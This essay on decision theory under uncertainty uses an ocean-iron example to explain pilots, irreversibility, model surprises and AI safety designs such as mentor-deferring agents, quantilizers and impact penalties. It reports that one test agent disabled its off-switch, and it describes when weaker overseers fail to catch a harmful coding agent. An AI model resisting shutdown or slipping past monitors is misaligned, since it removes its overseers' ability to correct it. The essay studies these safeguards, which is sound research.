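Suppose the ocean scheme is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, the iron works well in both climates and is worth 80 on average. If it is bad, the iron works badly in both and is worth 0. For a cost of 5, the policy-maker can run a pilot that shows which kind of scheme it is. It then goes ahead if the scheme is good, and otherwise builds the wind farm, which is worth 30. The expected value is

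½ × 80 + ½ × 30 − 5 = 50

Acting at once has an expected payoff of 40, and running the pilot has one of 55 before its cost. A policy-maker that only maximises expected payoff therefore runs the pilot, and would pay up to 15 for it.

The pilot has value only because its result can change the decision. A policy-maker who is already nearly sure what the result will be should pay very little for it.

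| Probability that the scheme is good | Best choice without a pilot | Value without a pilot | Value with a free pilot | Most the pilot is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Wind farm | 30 | 32.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.375 | Either | 30 | 48.75 | 18.75 |
| 0.5 | Ocean iron | 40 | 55 | 15 |
| 0.95 | Ocean iron | 76 | 77.5 | 1.5 |

Caution can make a pilot more or less attractive, depending on the kind of caution. In the next table, the first two agents use even odds again, while the maxmin agents use a range of probabilities.

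| Agent | Ocean iron now | Wind farm now | Free pilot, then choose | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 40 | 30 | 55 | 15 |
| Ignorance aversion, with 50 in φ | 25.5 | 30 | 48.8 | 18.8 |
| Maxmin, success has probability 0.2 to 0.8 | 16 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Maxmin, any probability of success | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The ignorance-averse agent applies φ separately in each state. With a free pilot, it gets 100 or 40 in s₁, which it values at 61.5, and 60 or 20 in s₂, which it values at 36.1. These values average 48.8.

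The agent in the last row judges the pilot by the case in which the scheme is certain to be bad. In that case it would build the wind farm, as it would have done without the pilot, so it refuses to pay anything for the pilot. Its caution therefore prevents it from learning whether caution is needed. Grant and Quiggin's strong precautionary principle has the same drawback. An agent that minimises its maximum regret does run the pilot at a cost of 5, because its regret is then at most 5, compared with up to 30 if it chooses the iron and up to 50 if it chooses the wind farm.

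### Waiting before an irreversible act

In a 1974 paper, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed projects that permanently destroy a natural area. They showed that an agent that expects to learn more should count the loss of its options against going ahead. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in a separate paper the same year, and neither result requires the agent to dislike risk.

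To see why, suppose the policy-maker funds one project in each of two decades, and each project yields half its usual total per decade. The wind farm yields 15 per decade. The iron yields 40 if the scheme is good and 0 if it is bad, for an average of 20. Scientists will discover which it is by the end of the first decade, whatever the policy-maker does. Once the iron is in the water, nobody can stop its effects.

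| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Iron now, with effects in both decades | 40 |
| Wind now, and a commitment today to iron in the second decade | 15 + 20 = 35 |
| Wind now, then whichever project is better | 15 + ½ × 40 + ½ × 15 = 42.5 |

If the policy-maker ignores what it will learn, it values acting now at 40 and waiting at 35, so it pours in the iron immediately. Allowing for the discovery raises the value of waiting to 42.5, so it waits. The difference of 7.5 is the value of being able to respond to new information, which Arrow and Fisher called "quasi-option value".

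The case for waiting depends on the iron being irreversible. If the policy-maker could stop a bad scheme after ten years and switch to wind, starting with the iron would be worth ½ × 80 + ½ × (0 + 15) = 47.5, more than waiting.

Whether to wait also depends on how much harm the delay would do. Waiting is better by only 2.5, so the policy-maker should act at once if ten more years without the iron would add more than 2.5 in damage. Some of that damage may be irreversible too, which is one reason the choice of default matters. And if scientists can learn about the iron only by pouring some in, the policy-maker will learn nothing by waiting and needs a pilot instead.

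### What a pilot cannot reveal

Oceanographers have carried out about a dozen small iron experiments since 1993. Most produced blooms of phytoplankton, but few showed how much carbon sank deep enough to stay out of the atmosphere. A pilot of this kind can miss several sorts of harm:

- **Delayed effects.** Doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women for about thirty years before researchers linked it, in 1971, to a rare cancer in some of their daughters.
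- **Effects of scale.** Blooms use up nutrients that currents would have carried elsewhere. The surrounding water can replenish a small patch, but treating a whole ocean might starve distant fisheries.
- **Effects that nobody measures.** A ship that records only the amount of phytoplankton will not detect a loss of oxygen in deeper water.

Suppose a good scheme always passes the pilot, but a bad one passes half the time. The pilot is then worth 47.5 before subtracting its cost and 42.5 after, which is still better than acting at once. But only two-thirds of the schemes that pass are now good, so the iron is worth about 53 after a successful pilot, not 80.

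If a bad scheme would yield −200 at full scale, even a successful pilot wouldn't justify going ahead, because the iron would be worth ⅔ × 80 − ⅓ × 200, or about −13. The policy-maker would build the wind farm whatever the result, so it shouldn't pay for the pilot. It needs a better test or a way to limit the damage.

Repeating the same pilot many times may not help. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) discusses identification problems, the econometricians' term for problems that remain however large the sample is. Suppose a team treats 100 patches of ocean with iron but loses the instruments in 20 of them, and the iron works in 60 of the other 80. If the team knows nothing about the missing patches, the success rate could be anything from 60 to 80 per cent. With 1,000 patches and the same rate of loss, the range would be just as wide.

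The team could assume that the lost patches resemble the others, which gives a success rate of 75 per cent. That would be wrong if the instruments tend to disappear in rough water, where the iron also tends to fail. A different kind of data would help more, such as satellite images of the lost patches.

In one set of US election polls from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted had responded. Dominitz and Manski calculate that, without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent.

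Even with complete data from the patches, the policy-maker would still have to judge whether a whole ocean would respond in the same way. Manski calls such a step "wishful extrapolation" when it relies on untenable assumptions. Scientists also have only one climate history to learn from, so they can't compare treated planets with untreated ones.

Dominitz and Manski doubt that current approaches to artificial intelligence will overcome these problems. They find that published machine-learning methods generally fill in missing values by assuming they resemble the observed ones, and more computing power doesn't make that assumption true. They accept that companies may have unpublished methods and that a future system might find a better approach. Their argument is strong against the idea that a machine could make up for missing evidence through calculation. But they assess methods and don't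 test what current systems can do, and a system might still help by suggesting a measurement that researchers had overlooked.

They also suggest that intelligence in decision-making is largely the ability to draw up a realistic list of states. If the list is too short, the agent may wrongly discard a good option because it looks worse than another in every listed state. If the list contains far-fetched states, the agent may keep a bad option because it would do well in one of them. In their later paper on degrees of membership, Dominitz and Manski concede that this advice is too loose, since it includes no method for drawing up such a list.

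### Learning from a surprise

A pilot can also produce a result that the agent thought impossible. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) analyses what an agent might do next. In the paper, the agent has beliefs about several causal models. Each model is a set of variables with equations for how they affect one another. The agent acts by setting some of the variables and then observes others.

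After most observations, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. If none of the models it believes in could have produced the observation, it abandons them and turns to a set of fallback beliefs, which it doesn't have to know in advance.

In one example, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start breeding cobras to collect the money, some of the snakes escape, and the payoff is −5. The governor's model doesn't include snake breeding, so he adopts one that does and withdraws the bounty.

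The governor discovers his mistake because his policy exposes it. In another example, a tribe believes that the sun will not rise unless its members perform a ritual before dawn. They have never skipped the ritual, and the sun has always risen, so everything they see fits their belief. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the agent's best act, given its beliefs, never produces evidence that would change them. A policy-maker who is convinced the iron would fail, and so never tries any, could remain wrong in the same way.

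When chance affects the results, an agent may never settle on a choice. Suppose it can press a left or a right button, and each wins half the time. The agent considers only two models, both wrong. In one, the right button wins 75 per cent of the time and the left 50 per cent. In the other, the numbers are reversed. If the agent keeps pressing the right button, it wins only half the time and becomes convinced that the left button is better. It then presses the left button until the evidence favours the right one again. It can go on switching forever because it never considers that both models might be wrong.

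Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that does suspect its models are incomplete. It can't predict what it might discover, but it gives each act a a probability ξ(a) of producing a surprise that would overturn its beliefs. It also has a rough estimate, v*, of how good or bad such a surprise would be. The value of an act a becomes

V(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × ordinary value of a

The ordinary value includes the immediate payoff and anything the agent expects to learn from its existing models. The table uses the earlier values of 30 for the wind farm, 50 for the pilot and 40 for the full ocean scheme. Their assumed probabilities of a surprise are 0, 0.2 and 0.5, respectively.

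| Value of a surprise (v*) | Wind farm | Pilot | Full ocean scheme | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | 30 | 28 | −10 | Wind farm |
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 20 | Pilot |
| 80 | 30 | 56 | 60 | Full ocean scheme |

Knowing that its models may be incomplete can therefore make the agent either more or less willing to explore. A possible surprise makes an act more attractive only if v* is higher than the act's ordinary value. Halpern and colleagues conclude that an agent will try an unpromising act for the sake of discovery only when it has no better option.

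The last row shows a weakness in the formula. The policy-maker prefers the full scheme to the pilot because the full scheme is more likely to produce a surprise. But the policy-maker could learn almost as much from a surprise in a small bay, with far less harm. The theory gives every surprise the same value, so it can't represent this advantage of starting small. The policy-maker could correct for this by using a separate v* for each act, but it would then have to estimate the harm from surprises it can't describe.

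### Asking a mentor

Some designs for artificial agents build caution into the decision rule. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised reinforcement learner, a program that learns from experience how to earn reward. The learner assigns a probability to each of many models of the world and updates these probabilities as it learns.

To choose an act, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a number β. It then applies the worst-case rule to those models alone. Suppose it has four models and is choosing between a new procedure and a familiar one.

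| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Expected reward from the new procedure | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Expected reward from the familiar procedure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If β is 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models. In both, the new procedure is worth at least 0.8, so the agent chooses it. If β is 0.95, the agent adds the third model, the new procedure's worst case drops to 0.3, and the agent chooses the familiar procedure.

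An agent this pessimistic might never try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human expert. It picks a world model and a model of the mentor's behaviour at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. It asks the mentor to act if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

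Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its probability of asking for help falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two buttons, one of which gives twice the reward of the other, the agent learns to press the better one more than half the time.

Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, such as the collapse of a fishery, one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the event happens, after which reward is zero forever. Any observation before the collapse that counts against this model also counts against the true one. If β is high enough, the agent will probably keep the model in its set. Any act that would cause the collapse then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something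 else or asks the mentor.

The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave to the model with the collapse. The designers don't have to describe the collapse, or even think of it, for this to hold. But if w is one in 100,000, β must be 0.9999999 to guarantee a probability of 99 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could act alone at first, so that the agent starts with more probability on the true model.

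The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models, so they don't cover an agent whose models are all wrong. The agent must also be able to represent a detector for the event within limits on computation. Calculating the probabilities is infeasible except with very simple models, and the performance results don't establish how long the agent will take to match its mentor.

The guarantee also applies equally to good and bad events. If nobody has ever treated an ocean with iron, and the mentor never does, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either, even if the iron would work. The agent relies on its mentor to try new things first, so its safety is limited by the mentor's judgement about when to try them.

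### Choosing from what a trusted source might do

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 as an alternative to agents that always choose the act with the highest estimated value. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each act that a trusted source might take. It ranks the acts by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks an act from that fraction at random.

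*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula that divides the trusted source's probability for each act above the cut-off by q. Acts exactly at the cut-off share the remaining probability. No act can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source.

Suppose the trusted source would choose a disastrous act one time in 10,000, and the estimated values of its acts are evenly spread from 0 to 100.

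| Fraction kept (q) | Average estimated value | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1% |

An agent that always chose the top act would get an estimated value of 100, but it might choose the disaster every time if the estimates left out what made that act disastrous. Choosing at random from the top tenth gives up 5 in estimated value and limits the chance of disaster to one in a thousand. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. Nobody has to inspect each apple as long as almost all of them are good.

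A quantilizer can therefore be fairly safe without understanding any particular act, but someone has to supply a safe base distribution. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such distributions come from. A base distribution of past government decisions wouldn't help much with the iron, because no government has treated a whole ocean. A distribution of expert proposals would include the scheme, but nobody knows how many of those proposals would be disastrous.

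The protection also weakens over a series of choices. If an agent keeps the top half at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of acts up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it was under the trusted source. Designers must also decide how selective the agent should be. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a similar agent with a fixed threshold and leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust its threshold from experience.

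### Limiting what an act changes

An agent can also be cautious about acts that would greatly change what it could do later. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a version of this idea called attainable utility preservation. It is meant for agents whose stated goal leaves out something the designers care about, such as a robot rewarded for crossing a room but not for keeping a vase intact.

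The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its main task. For each goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(a), the reward it could go on to earn towards that goal if it took the act a now. It compares this with the reward it could earn if it did nothing for one step:

penalty(a) = the sum, over all auxiliary goals, of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|

The agent divides the penalty by the total reward it could earn towards these goals after doing nothing. It multiplies the result by a number λ and subtracts the product from the reward for the main task. The table shows an invented example with λ = 0.67.

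| | Do nothing | Careful route | Shortcut that breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable reward for goal 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attainable reward for goal 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Attainable reward for goal 3 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Reward for the main task | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Reward after the penalty | 0 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The agent takes the careful route. It would take the shortcut if λ were below 0.4.

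Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, so the goals don't have to mention vases. They reasoned that an act that interferes with many goals will probably also interfere with the one the designers forgot to specify. In small simulated worlds, as few as five random goals could prevent side effects. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then found in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) that a single random goal helped an agent avoid many side effects in more complicated simulations. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes a related proposal by Krakovna and colleagues, which rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks.

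The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent about to be shut down could disable its off-switch without a penalty, because staying on would only increase what it could achieve. Even so, the simplest version of the agent disabled the switch in one of the tests. It compared acting with doing nothing for a single step, but the shutdown was two steps away, so the penalty left out most of the difference. Turner and colleagues suggest using a model to look further ahead.

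This caution reduces performance. In the tests, an agent with λ above 1 never finished a task that ended when the agent reached its goal, because finishing would have left it unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. When λ was too low, the side effects returned.

A limit of attainable utility preservation that matters more for poorly understood acts is that an agent can't calculate the penalty for the iron without predicting how the iron would affect its other goals. If it doesn't know that a bloom could damage a fishery, it won't add a penalty for that. The method helps when designers have left something out of the agent's goals, but much less when the agent can't predict what its act will do.

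*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty for language-model agents. It uses scores from a group of overseers, which could be smaller models or simple safety checks, instead of attainable rewards. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an act and their scores for a safe baseline, such as doing nothing.

The agent also adjusts λ as it goes along. After each act, it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and applies the rule

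new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

where α is the rate of losses the designers will accept and η sets the size of each adjustment. If α is 0.05, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95η, and an act with no loss lowers it by 0.05η. Nineteen safe acts therefore cancel out one failure.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. In their tests on coding tasks and text-based games, violation rates closely matched the targets. Weaker overseers also constrained a stronger coding agent that the experimenters had deliberately made harmful.

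This guarantee holds only if the agent can fall back on a baseline that rarely causes losses and the overseers can tell harmful acts from that baseline. If every overseer gives a harmful act the same score as doing nothing, the act's penalty is zero however high λ is. The agent must also observe its losses, and it becomes more cautious only after they occur. This is a reasonable way to control an agent that makes thousands of small, recoverable mistakes, but it offers little protection when the first failure could be an irreversible, ocean-wide collapse.
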